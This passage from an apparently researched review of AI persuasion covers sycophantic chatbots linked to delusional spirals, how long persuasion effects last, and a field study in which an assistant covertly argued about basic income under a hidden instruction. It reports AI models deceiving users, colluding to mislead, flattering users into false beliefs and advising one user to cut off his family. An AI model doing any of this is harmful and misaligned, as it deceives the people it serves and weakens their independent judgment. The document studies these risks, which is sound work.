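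The essay assumes that AIs can already do any remote job better than people, that different models cooperate in deceiving users, and that nobody has taken precautions. Even then, its prediction is fairly limited, which is that such an AI would convince most people of something slightly outlandish, like the adviser's disloyalty, but not that one plus one is three.

One objection is that governments will adopt AI too slowly for this to happen. The essay counters with examples of rapid adoption, including the US defence secretary's announcement in January 2026 that Grok would operate inside the Pentagon's network. Another objection is that the truth will come out because the people a lie harms will object. The essay responds by citing how long tobacco executives maintained that smoking was safe. That is a poor comparison, since the executives had money at stake and were not relying on a misleading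 adviser. The public did come to accept that smoking is dangerous, though it took decades.

The most promising reply is that a rival AI would expose the lie. The essay accepts that this could help, but only if the rival wants to expose the lie and can. It therefore recommends having AIs with conflicting goals check one another, and avoiding large shared memories that would let copies of one model coordinate. The experiments with two advisers support the first recommendation, at least for factual questions. They also show that a private chat lacks someone whose job is to arrange the opposition.

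No experiment has tested this scenario. The news surveys suggest that most people still have sources other than chatbots, though they don't measure how much of the material from those sources was written with a language model's help. A milder form of the problem can arise without a misaligned AI. If a user, the user's brother and a local reporter all ask the same popular model about a planning rule, they may all repeat the same mistake and find each other's agreement reassuring.

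### When the chatbot takes the place of other people

Hearing the other side takes time and attention, and some people give most of theirs to the chatbot. The article *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift towards strange convictions over days or weeks, and lists withdrawal from human contact among the less obvious harms of heavy use. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, finds that problematic use, marked by dependency and withdrawal, goes along with symptoms of mental illness. The link could run either way, since people who are ill or lonely have more reason to talk to a chatbot.

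Repeated use might also weaken users' objections, even if they stay in touch with everyone they know. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people in the US and the UK for four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. The researchers searched the conversations for phrases such as "you're right" and "that makes sense". By this count, agreement with the AI rose from 20.9 per cent in the first session to 28.5 per cent in the last, though elsewhere the paper gives the starting figure as 23.0 per cent.

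The chatbot in the study argued for the correct answer, so it was reasonable for participants to learn to agree with it more often. They also kept challenging it, with the measure of how much they questioned the AI rising from 12.8 to 17.7 per cent and then falling to 15.6. The study therefore can't show that people stop resisting a chatbot once they are used to it.

More worryingly, participants did worse when they judged items without the AI. By the fourth week, their accuracy on new items straight after a chat was 15.3 points lower than in the first session, almost entirely because they missed more fakes. Their accuracy before each session's chat fell by only 6.8 points, which could be chance. Dependence on the AI or fatigue might explain this pattern, but the two are hard to separate without a group that did the same task and never used the AI. Rani and colleagues also sorted participants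 by how their attitudes changed, but they quote the same person as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

Participants talked to this chatbot three times in a month and otherwise lived as usual. The cases that have caused the most alarm involve far heavier use and a different kind of influence. In those cases, the chatbot usually isn't promoting a position. It tends to be sycophantic, agreeing with users and flattering them, so they hear their own ideas back with added support.

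In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o where the researchers could identify the model. They used a language model to label the messages, and its labels matched human judgements about 78 per cent of the time. More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy, but that total includes messages that only summarised what the user had written, as a good listener might. The share of chatbot messages that credited the user or the user's ideas with great significance, 37.5 per cent, is more informative.

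When counter-evidence did come up, the chatbots sometimes dismissed it. A friend's objection may therefore fail to persuade a user who then asks the chatbot about it.

In individual cases, a chatbot can cut a user off from other people. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant who began by using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family, who might have argued with him.

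Doctors have published similar reports. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital with delusions and hallucinations. Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages from over three months in which a chatbot suggested she had supernatural powers. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice.

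Such reports can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Drugs had brought on the man's episode, Torres was taking ketamine, and the girl had a fever and had not been sleeping. Psychiatrists also define a delusion as a belief that persists despite conflicting evidence. Family and friends may be unable to persuade someone who has one, so the illness could explain why other people had no influence.

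#### A model of a user and an agreeable chatbot

Chandra and colleagues asked whether agreement alone could mislead even a perfectly rational person. In their model, a user wonders whether vaccines are safe and starts out 50 per cent sure that they are. In each round she states an opinion picked at random in proportion to her beliefs, so if she is 70 per cent sure of danger, she says "dangerous" 70 per cent of the time. The chatbot then looks at two new facts and reports one. Vaccines are safe in the model, so each fact has a 60 per cent chance of pointing to safety and a 40 per cent chance of pointing to danger.

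The user knows these percentages and revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. Each fact multiplies the odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other. She has to hear twelve more facts for danger than for safety to become 99 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous. If an impartial chatbot picks one of the two facts at random each time, this happens in fewer than one conversation in a hundred.

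A sycophantic chatbot picks the fact that best supports what she has just said. Even if it may report only true facts, it has two to choose from, and at least one of them points to danger in 64 per cent of rounds (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). When she says "safe", it reports a fact for danger only if both facts point that way, which happens in 16 per cent of rounds. If p is her current belief in danger, the chance that the next fact supports danger is:

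**0.64p + 0.16(1 − p)**

This passes one half when p is about 0.71. Beyond that point, a chatbot that always flatters her will, on average, push her further into a false belief using only facts.

In the simulations, false certainty became more common even when the chatbot was sycophantic in only one reply out of ten. When it was sycophantic in every reply and free to invent facts, half of all users became 99 per cent sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. Restricting the chatbot to true facts and warning users that it might be sycophantic each lowered the rate, but neither eliminated false certainty. Warned users were less likely to become falsely certain with an extremely sycophantic chatbot than with a moderately sycophantic one, because the extreme sycophancy was easier to detect.

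The modelled user hears only from the chatbot, but adding outside sources to the model gives an idea of how much they could help. If a user is almost certain of the falsehood and her chatbot always flatters her with true facts, each reply moves her tally an average of 0.28 facts towards danger (0.64 − 0.36). An impartial fact from a friend or a newspaper moves it back towards safety by an average of 0.2 facts (0.6 − 0.4). One outside fact per reply would therefore slow her movement towards danger, and two would reverse it.

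Real chatbots are less extreme. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements in which 50 to 70 per cent of replies were sycophantic. If 60 per cent are sycophantic and the chatbot uses only true facts, each reply moves the tally by an average of 0.6 × 0.28 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.088 facts, and one outside fact for every two replies reverses the drift. If the chatbot can also invent facts, the user needs almost three outside facts per reply. A person who asks a chatbot about vaccines once a week could easily hear that many, but someone who exchanges hundreds of messages a day could not. The heavy user would also have to give the outside facts as much weight as the chatbot's.

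#### How common these cases are

Case reports don't show how many people are affected, but several groups have made estimates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and how many seem unusually attached to the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude confirmed delusions or offered made-up information, and those in which a user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief.

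For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at an American medical centre. Researchers in Denmark screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness, according to Fortune (2026). PsyPost reports that they found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed them, including 11 whose delusions got worse.

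| Source | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weekly ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of users |
| OpenAI | Weekly ChatGPT users with signs of heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% of users |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% of conversations |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude conversations in which such a distortion appeared to have happened | 0.048% of conversations |
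| Bergson and colleagues | Patients whose notes describe chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 0.013% of patients |
| Danish records study | Patients whose notes describe potentially harmful chatbot use | about 0.07% of patients |

The percentages look similar but measure different things. OpenAI's first figure includes people who would have been ill anyway, and the company warns that its detection method produces false alarms. It still represents a large number of people, since Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million, and 0.07 per cent of that is about 560,000.

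Sharma and colleagues regard their count of actual distortions as a minimum, because users who act on a false belief may never return to mention it. They found that Claude more often validated what users already believed than invented something new, and that the distortion usually grew as the conversation went on. Both findings fit the model of the agreeable chatbot.

The medical figures are probably too low, since they include only cases that a doctor noticed and wrote down. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that such notes are becoming more frequent. The increase could come from more harm, more chatbot use, or more doctors asking about it.

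Bergson and colleagues identified 28 cases. In 18 of them, the chatbot had made existing symptoms worse by validating distorted ideas, while it seemed to have set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Seventeen of the patients were having their first psychotic episode, so an agreeable chatbot may do the most damage early in an illness. But *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the evidence so far cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. These counts also don't record how much contact the patients still had with other people, which a test of displacement would need.

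## How much of the change remains after weeks and months

Rebuttals, other news and forgetting can all reduce a chatbot's persuasive effect. Researchers measure their combined result by recontact, a later survey of the same participants. Retention is the share of the immediate effect that remains at recontact. If users end a conversation 10 points above comparable people and are 4 points above them a month later, retention is 40 per cent.

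Until 2026, studies of persuasive chatbots had followed participants for no more than one or two months. In a newer study with follow-ups of up to ten months, much less of the effect remained.

### Conspiracy beliefs after two months

The best-known result is also one of the most durable. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo argue against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed. Belief fell by about 20 per cent in relative terms, so someone who began 80 per cent sure of a theory would end about 64 per cent sure. The effect remained two months later.

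In 2026 *Science*, which had published the paper, issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers while a journal examines a problem. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the notice came after the researchers found inconsistencies in their own dataset. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had not applied their rules for screening participants consistently, and that a programming error had added stray rows to the public data. The researchers told the journal that a corrected analysis gave effects of the same direction and similar size.

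Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026. The new abstract still reports a fall of about 20 per cent and an effect after two months, with 2,044 people in the main analyses, so the errors don't seem to have produced the result. However, the follow-ups at ten days and two months both come from the first experiment. Its corrected sample has 748 people, including a control group, so the evidence for durability comes from far fewer than 2,044 people.

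Later experiments, including the two that Costello and colleagues published in *Just the Facts*, reproduced the immediate effect.

### Political opinions after one month

Changes in political opinions lasted less well. In their 2025 study of British policy issues, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again one month after a conversation with GPT-4o. The immediate effect was about 9 points. A month later, 36 per cent of it remained in one group and 42 per cent in another, or between 3 and 4 points.

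The American election study is harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues surveyed voters again more than a month after a chatbot had argued for Harris or Trump. The original gap between the two groups was only 2.9 points, so they expected a direct comparison to miss any remaining effect. They planned instead to estimate how well each person's shift during the conversation predicted how far that person remained from their starting point at the follow-up. For example, a voter who moved from 40 to 50 during the chat and stood at 43.4 at the follow-up kept 3.4 of the 10 points. Across all participants, an estimated 34 per cent of the shift remained (95% interval 23 to 44).

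That calculation does not quite measure how much of the persuasive effect lasts, because the effect is a difference between groups. Suppose answering questions about the election makes one voter warm to Harris by five points and another cool towards her by five, whichever chatbot they talk to, and both changes last. The calculation would count these shifts as lasting, though neither chatbot caused them. Lin and colleagues consider such influences very unlikely, because only about eight minutes separated the first two ratings.

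In a direct comparison of the groups, 26 per cent of the gap remained, or about three quarters of a point, a difference that could be due to chance.

The results for voting intentions show how unstable such small differences are. At the follow-up, the gap between the two groups in intentions to vote for Harris had barely changed, from 3.1 percentage points to 3.0, while the gap for Trump had shrunk from 2.2 points to 0.04. One effect is unlikely to have lasted completely while the other vanished, so chance probably explains much of the contrast.

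About a third of the effect persisted. Vargiu and Nai think this answers the suspicion that the first shifts were volatile and inconsequential, but it does so only in part. People whose views shifted during the conversation tended to keep some of that shift, though the evidence that the two groups still differed is weak.

### Follow-ups of a week or two

Experiments on other subjects have given very different results, even over short periods. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 American Democrats chatted with a bot for five minutes, some about how Republicans think about environmental policy and others about cats and dogs. The first group felt warmer towards Republicans afterwards, but most of the difference had gone within a week. The small difference that remained was largest among the most extreme partisans.

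By contrast, *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports no detectable fading after two weeks. The study followed 400 people and measured intellectual humility, roughly a person's readiness to accept that they may be wrong. The effect at two weeks was 102 per cent of its initial size, but the uncertainty interval is wide enough that about half the effect could have been lost.

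*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) even reports a slightly larger effect after two weeks. The researchers compared a chatbot that tried to shift participants' moral judgements in a chosen direction with a neutral chatbot. On their index of persuasion, the difference between the two was 0.107 straight after the conversation and 0.128 two weeks later. Only about 50 people took part, and the later difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043), so the increase is no reason to think that persuasion grows with time.

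### AI against expert human persuaders

The longest follow-up comes from the contest between AI and human experts that Hackenburg and colleagues began in October 2025. The human persuaders, like the AI, spoke privately with one listener at a time, and nobody else was there to argue the other side.

Participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy. A website then matched them live with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. They exchanged typed messages for a median of six turns and 14 minutes, then rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI persuaders were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, instructed to persuade by providing information.

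The researchers recruited three groups of human persuaders. The first group were ordinary members of the public. The second were the 87 best performers in a four-round tournament the researchers ran, in which 1,154 people competed to persuade others. The third were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for time spent researching them and could win up to £1,000.

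Later, 43 of the debaters returned to spend eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. In another study, the researchers hired 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

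| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control group, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

After coaching, the debaters made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness improved by about one point, which could be chance. The researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect in the first two studies, and none exceeded the AI's average.

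The AI lost its lead when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its replies. An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The researchers made one version of the AI wait about 92 seconds and write about 55 words. The difference between this version and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The restricted AI also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in their effects. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. Listeners were hardly any more likely to think a persuader was making things up when more of the claims were false.

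In *Just the Facts*, however, halving the length of a debunking chatbot's replies did not make it less effective. The expert study cut replies to less than a fifth of their length, so the two results could both hold if extra material stops helping beyond a certain point. The expert study also changed speed and length together, so it can't show which mattered.

Neither the AI nor the humans faced an opponent, so the lack of one does not explain why the AI beat the humans. It could still matter indirectly. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may give listeners less opportunity to think of objections, which an opponent could raise for them.

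#### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back. Of those who had discussed policy, 2,782 rated the same positions again five to ten months (typically ten) after their conversations.

| Persuader | Immediate effect, in points | Effect at follow-up, in points | 95% interval at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

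The AI's effect had shrunk to 14 per cent of its original size, and the humans' effect to 5 per cent, which is not distinguishable from zero. The AI's effect was still larger than the humans' by 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4), down from more than five at the start.

Psychologists have found that people who change their minds without weighing the arguments carefully tend to change back sooner. If the AI had won by overwhelming people, its effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders' effect. Hackenburg and colleagues saw no sign of this. The share of the immediate effect that remained was at least as large for the AI as for the humans, but both estimates are imprecise. If the immediate effects are treated as exact, the intervals run from 3 to 26 per cent for the AI and up to 26 per cent for the humans.

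The human persuaders had no opponent in these conversations, and some were among the best debaters in the world, yet their effect was undetectable by the time of the follow-up. A conversation can evidently have very little lasting effect even when nobody argues the other side.

#### Donations

The researchers tested behaviour as well as opinions. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £820,000 for the charity.

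Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, participants received a new £1 and again chose how much to donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers then had a detectable effect. The AI's lead over the canvassers fell from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence (95% interval −2.2 to 5.0). Even at the top of that interval, about two thirds of the lead had gone.

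The first result still matters, because the charity kept the money from the first round regardless of how the donors felt months later. A persuader who wants a donation, a purchase or a vote tomorrow only needs the effect to last until then.

### The results side by side

| Topic and source | Immediate effect | Delay | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories (Costello and colleagues, 2024) | Belief down about 20% | 2 months | Effect still present |
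| British policy, GPT-4o (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | About 9 points | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Harris or Trump (Lin and colleagues) | Gap of 2.9 points | Over 1 month | 34%, or 26% by direct comparison |
| British policy, newer AIs (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 12.9 points | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| British policy, human persuaders (same study) | 7.3 points | 5 to 10 months | 5%, not detectable |
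| Donations after talking to an AI (same study) | 21.3 pence of £1 | About 4.5 months | Not detectable |
| Warmth towards Republicans (*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*) | Warmer feelings | 1 week | Mostly gone |
| Intellectual humility (*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*) | 0.41 SD | 2 weeks | 102% |
| Moral judgements (*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*) | 0.107 on an index | 2 weeks | About 120%, very uncertain |

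The delay before follow-up doesn't fully explain why some changes lasted better than others. Increased warmth towards the other party mostly disappeared within a week, while an effect on conspiracy beliefs was still there after two months.

### The shape of the decline

The two British studies concern similar subjects, so together they give a rough idea of how a political effect fades. The simplest assumption is that it fades at a constant rate, like a radioactive substance. If 40 per cent remains after one month, the half-life, the time in which half of the effect disappears, is:

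**ln 2 ÷ ln(1 ÷ 0.4) = 0.693 ÷ 0.916 ≈ 0.76 months**

If 40 per cent of the effect remained after each month, it would halve about every 23 days. After ten months, the remaining share would be 0.4 to the tenth power, or about 0.01 per cent, so an effect of 12.9 points would have shrunk to roughly a thousandth of a point. But Hackenburg and colleagues found 1.9 points.

A fast decline followed by a slow one fits better. If 14 per cent of the effect never fades and the other 86 per cent has a half-life of about two and a half weeks, the total remaining after one month is also 40 per cent.

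| Time since the conversation | Remaining at a constant rate | Remaining with a lasting 14% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 81% | 79% |
| 1 month | 40% | 40% |
| 2 months | 16% | 22% |
| 5 months | 1% | 14% |
| 10 months | 0.01% | 14% |

The two curves are almost identical for the first month, so a study that ends then can't show whether any of the change will remain at the end of the year.

The tail could reflect differences between people. If 14 people in a hundred keep their whole change and the rest lose theirs within a few months, the average follows the second curve even though nobody keeps 14 per cent. Those who keep their change may have formed a firm opinion during the conversation, like the people in Chong and Druckman's experiments who kept an early opinion after forgetting the reasons for it. The follow-up averages don't show whether this is so.

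The one-month and ten-month figures come from different studies, with different AI models, instructions and issues, so the newer models' effects may simply have faded more slowly from the start. But if the effect faded at a constant rate and 14 per cent remained after ten months, 82 per cent would have remained after one month, about double the share that remained with GPT-4o. Even if the true effect at ten months was only 0.4 points, the bottom of the interval, about 71 per cent would have remained after one month. It is therefore more likely that the fading slowed over time, though how much of the effect lasts is uncertain. A single study that surveyed separate groups after one week, one month, three months and ten months would settle the matter.

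### Forgetting and competition look the same

A recontact survey measures how much of the effect is left, but not why the rest has gone. Between the two surveys, participants read news, talk to friends and see campaign messages, and some of this contradicts the chatbot. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* similarly explains that its researchers expected the effect of a five-minute chat to fade because people have built up their feelings about the other party over years, and the media presumably reinforce those feelings every day.

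This matters for the formula for the average shift, q × (s × r − k × c), because a recontact survey measures forgetting (r) and rebuttals (k × c) together. In the earlier example, forgetting reduced a 10-point shift to 4 points and rebuttals reduced it to 2, so measured retention would be 20 per cent.

Someone who used that 20 per cent as r and then subtracted 2 points for rebuttals would conclude that nothing remained. But the rebuttals had already done their work before the follow-up. With measured retention, the calculation is simpler:

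**average shift = q × s × measured retention**

If two people in a hundred have a conversation like those in the expert study, average opinion moves by about 0.26 points on the day of the conversation (0.02 × 12.9). By the follow-up, about 0.04 points of that change remains (0.02 × 1.9). Neither figure needs further reduction for the ordinary competing influences that participants met between the conversation and the follow-up.

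The same 20 per cent can also have quite different causes:

| What happened to a 10-point effect | Left after forgetting | Removed by rebuttals | Left at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| People forgot, and nobody answered the chatbot | 2 points | 0 points | 2 points |
| Some of each | 4 points | 2 points | 2 points |
| People forgot nothing, but rebuttals reached them | 10 points | 8 points | 2 points |

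In the first case, the persuader would gain nothing from extra protection from opponents. In the last, a chatbot's entire effect would last if nobody else discussed the topic. How much of the change lasts on a prominent national issue is therefore a poor guide to how much lasts on an obscure local planning rule.

The gap can shrink even if the user's view doesn't change. Suppose a chatbot uses a good argument to raise its user's support for a tax from 50 to 60. A month later, newspapers pick up the same argument, and support among people who never talked to the chatbot rises from 50 to 58. The user already knew the argument and stays at 60. The gap has fallen from 10 points to 2, so retention is 20 per cent, although the user has neither forgotten anything nor heard an argument against the tax.

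None of the studies in the table randomly varied what participants heard between the surveys, so none can separate these explanations. An experiment could partly separate them by sending some participants messages against the chatbot's position in the following weeks and sending others unrelated messages. It could also use an invented dispute, say between two fictional towns, which participants would never hear about again, so any loss would have to come from forgetting or from people's own second thoughts. But people may forget a fictional dispute faster than an issue that affects them, such as taxes, so researchers should be careful about applying the result to real politics.

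### Why factual beliefs may last longer

The effect on conspiracy beliefs was still present after two months, but well under half of the effect on British policy opinions remained after one month. One reason could be that a factual belief often depends on a few specific claims. If someone believes in a conspiracy because of one puzzling photograph, a good explanation of the photograph removes the main support for the belief. The person may later forget the details but still remember that the photograph has an explanation.

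In Zaller's model, a few new reasons from a chatbot count for less when an opinion already draws on many, as an opinion about a tax usually does. A person can also accept every fact the chatbot gave and still oppose the tax because they care more about fairness than revenue.

The amount of competing argument may also differ by topic. National news regularly covers both sides of a tax debate but gives many conspiracy theories little attention. A person who stops believing one may hear few arguments for believing it again, unless friends or favourite websites supply them.

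There is still little evidence for such a difference. The conspiracy study measured how strongly people believed a theory they had described themselves, while the British study used policy statements that the researchers had written. None of the debunking studies in the table followed people for ten months, so the effect of debunking may shrink later. The results for humility and moral judgements don't fit a simple division between facts and attitudes, although both come from short follow-ups with wide margins of error.

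### Dropouts and polite answers

Some people never answer the second survey. If people whose minds changed back are less likely to answer it, the share of the change that lasts will look too high. Lin and colleagues lost 16 per cent of their participants and repeated their calculation on the pessimistic assumption that all of these people had gone back to their original opinions. The estimated share of the change in candidate preference that remained fell from 34 to 25 per cent.

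The expert study lost more people. Of the roughly 4,050 who took part in the policy conversations, about 69 per cent came back. If the effect had vanished in everyone else, the average would be about 1.3 points instead of 1.9. That is probably too pessimistic, since people also ignore surveys because they are busy or have left the website that recruited them.

People who had talked to an AI returned at about the same rate as those who had talked to a human; uneven dropout would have been a bigger problem. The AI's lead also remained in two checks for selective dropout. The researchers did not register a plan for the follow-up in advance, but they analysed it with the same statistical models as before.

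Participants may also say what they think the researchers want to hear. After 14 minutes of arguments for a policy, they can easily guess what that is, and some might raise their rating by a few points out of politeness. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that such behaviour can hardly explain an effect that remains months later, when people have little reason to remember which side their partner took. It also can't easily explain why the AI persuaded people more than the humans did, since all the persuaders openly argued for a position and participants had not been told whether theirs was an AI or a human.

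Politeness could still have inflated the immediate effect, which would make retention look too low. If 3 of the AI's 12.9 points were politeness, it moved people 9.9 points, and the 1.9 points left at follow-up are 19 per cent of that. The number of points left at follow-up is therefore a better guide to lasting influence than the percentage retained, which depends on how much of the first answer was sincere.

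### One conversation or many

Each of these figures measures how much of the effect remained after one study's conversations. A chatbot that people use every week could return to the subject before the earlier effect had gone. Suppose each conversation adds 10 points and 40 per cent of the accumulated effect remains a month later. With one conversation a month, the effect is 10 points after the first, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third. It levels off at about 16.7 points just after each conversation and 6.7 just before the next.

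Later conversations probably add less than the assumed 10 points each. By the third, the chatbot has used its best facts, and the user may be tired of the subject or suspicious of a chatbot that keeps bringing it up. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future research, and say that AI's real influence may depend on how often people have them.

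## An eight-week test of hidden persuasion in everyday use

Survey experiments can't show how often persuasive conversations happen, because researchers pay people to have them. In their 2026 field experiment, Velez and colleagues let users choose what to talk about. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot slipped arguments about a single policy into conversations about other things. This is covert persuasion, as opposed to overt persuasion, in which the chatbot spends the whole conversation arguing for a position.

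### The hidden instruction

The researchers built a chatbot platform with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. The 4,423 people who enrolled first used it for about four weeks, with small payments for tasks such as planning a trip. People who already used another chatbot could bring their preferences with them. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups:

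- The covert group (1,422 people) had an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions.
- The control group (1,106 people) had the same assistant without the instruction.
- The overt group (632 people) also had the ordinary assistant for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

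The assistant's hidden instruction was to watch for conversations about jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty. It could then add one or two sentences for or against basic income, at most once per conversation, and only where they fitted naturally. A second AI model deleted closing paragraphs that seemed forced. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

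Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they wanted a subject on which persuasion would be easy. Politicians seldom discuss it, so many Americans have no settled opinion of it. It is also relevant to many everyday questions about work and money, and AI companies have a plausible motive for promoting it as a response to jobs lost to AI.

### One conversation against eight weeks

In the final survey, participants answered three questions about basic income, had a short chat, and answered the same questions again. The overt group received arguments against their view during the chat, while everyone else chatted about autumn. The table gives the results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out people's answers are, and on more familiar scales.

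| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.07 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 SD |
| Shift on a scale from 0 to 100 | about 1 point | about 12 points |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The overt conversation moved people about as much as the AI persuaders did in the British expert study, so these participants were not unusually hard to persuade. The covert effect was about a tenth as large and barely distinguishable from zero. Weekly surveys detected no effect at any point in the eight weeks, and no sign that one was building up.

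The 0.034 figure is an average over the whole covert group, including people whose assistant never argued about basic income. Simply comparing those who did receive an argument with the control group would be misleading, because people who often talk about money may differ from other users. Velez and colleagues instead divided the average effect by the difference that the hidden instruction made to who received an argument. It raised the share of people who met at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction changed nobody else's opinion, the whole effect must come from those people:

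**0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD**

The researchers' own estimate, from unrounded figures, is 0.068 SD (95% interval 0.00 to 0.14). This estimate would be slightly too high if people's views also shifted after hearing basic income mentioned without a clear argument.

By this calculation, the tenfold difference has two parts. The assistant's arguments never reached about half of the group, which roughly halved the average effect. Among the people they did reach, the arguments had less than a fifth of the effect of an overt conversation. In this experiment, then, the weakness of the arguments reduced the average effect more than the failure to reach people did.

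Timing explains some of that weakness. The researchers measured the overt effect immediately, but people in the covert group might have seen their last argument weeks before the survey. If the overt effect had faded to 40 per cent of its original size within a month, roughly as GPT-4o's did in the 2025 British study, about 0.14 SD would have remained, which is still twice the covert estimate.

Velez and colleagues found larger covert effects among people who had recently talked about a suitable subject. In the 24 per cent who had done so within a day of the final survey, the effect was 0.099 SD, or 0.14 SD for those who had received an argument. When the researchers widened the window to a week, the effects fell to 0.059 and 0.087 SD.

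These figures suggest, but don't establish, that covert arguments work well at first and then lose their effect. The researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and they defined the groups by what people chose to talk about, so someone who had discussed the economy the day before may differ from other users in many ways. The assistant also mentioned basic income in only about 11 per cent of conversations on a suitable subject, so most people who discussed the economy probably didn't hear about it that day.

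### Few openings and short arguments

Basic income came up in about 3.4 per cent of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, the assistant had mentioned it to only a third of the group, although the researchers had expected it to reach almost everyone. They therefore changed the platform for all three groups, adding an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics to the home page. By the end, 60 per cent of the covert group had encountered basic income. Without the new features, reaching that many people would have taken an estimated 11 more weeks.

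Other political subjects would have offered even fewer chances for persuasion. About 1.8 per cent of conversations on the platform were about economic problems and 4.5 per cent were about everyday money and work. The war in Iran came up in 0.7 per cent, immigration in 0.3 per cent and abortion in 0.04 per cent.

When the assistant did find an opening, it said little about basic income. Sentences that named the policy totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Arguments against the policy often began by conceding its benefits, so the assistant itself supplied a counter-message. This may be why covert persuasion moved supporters of basic income by only 0.022 SD, compared with 0.057 SD for opponents. The overt conversation moved supporters further than opponents (0.42 against 0.22 SD), so supporters were not harder to persuade in general.

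More exposure to the covert persuasion did not change people's views more. The researchers took each person's conversations from the first four weeks and tested how often the covert assistant would have raised basic income in them. The third of the group with the highest predicted rates went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the lowest, but they were no more persuaded.

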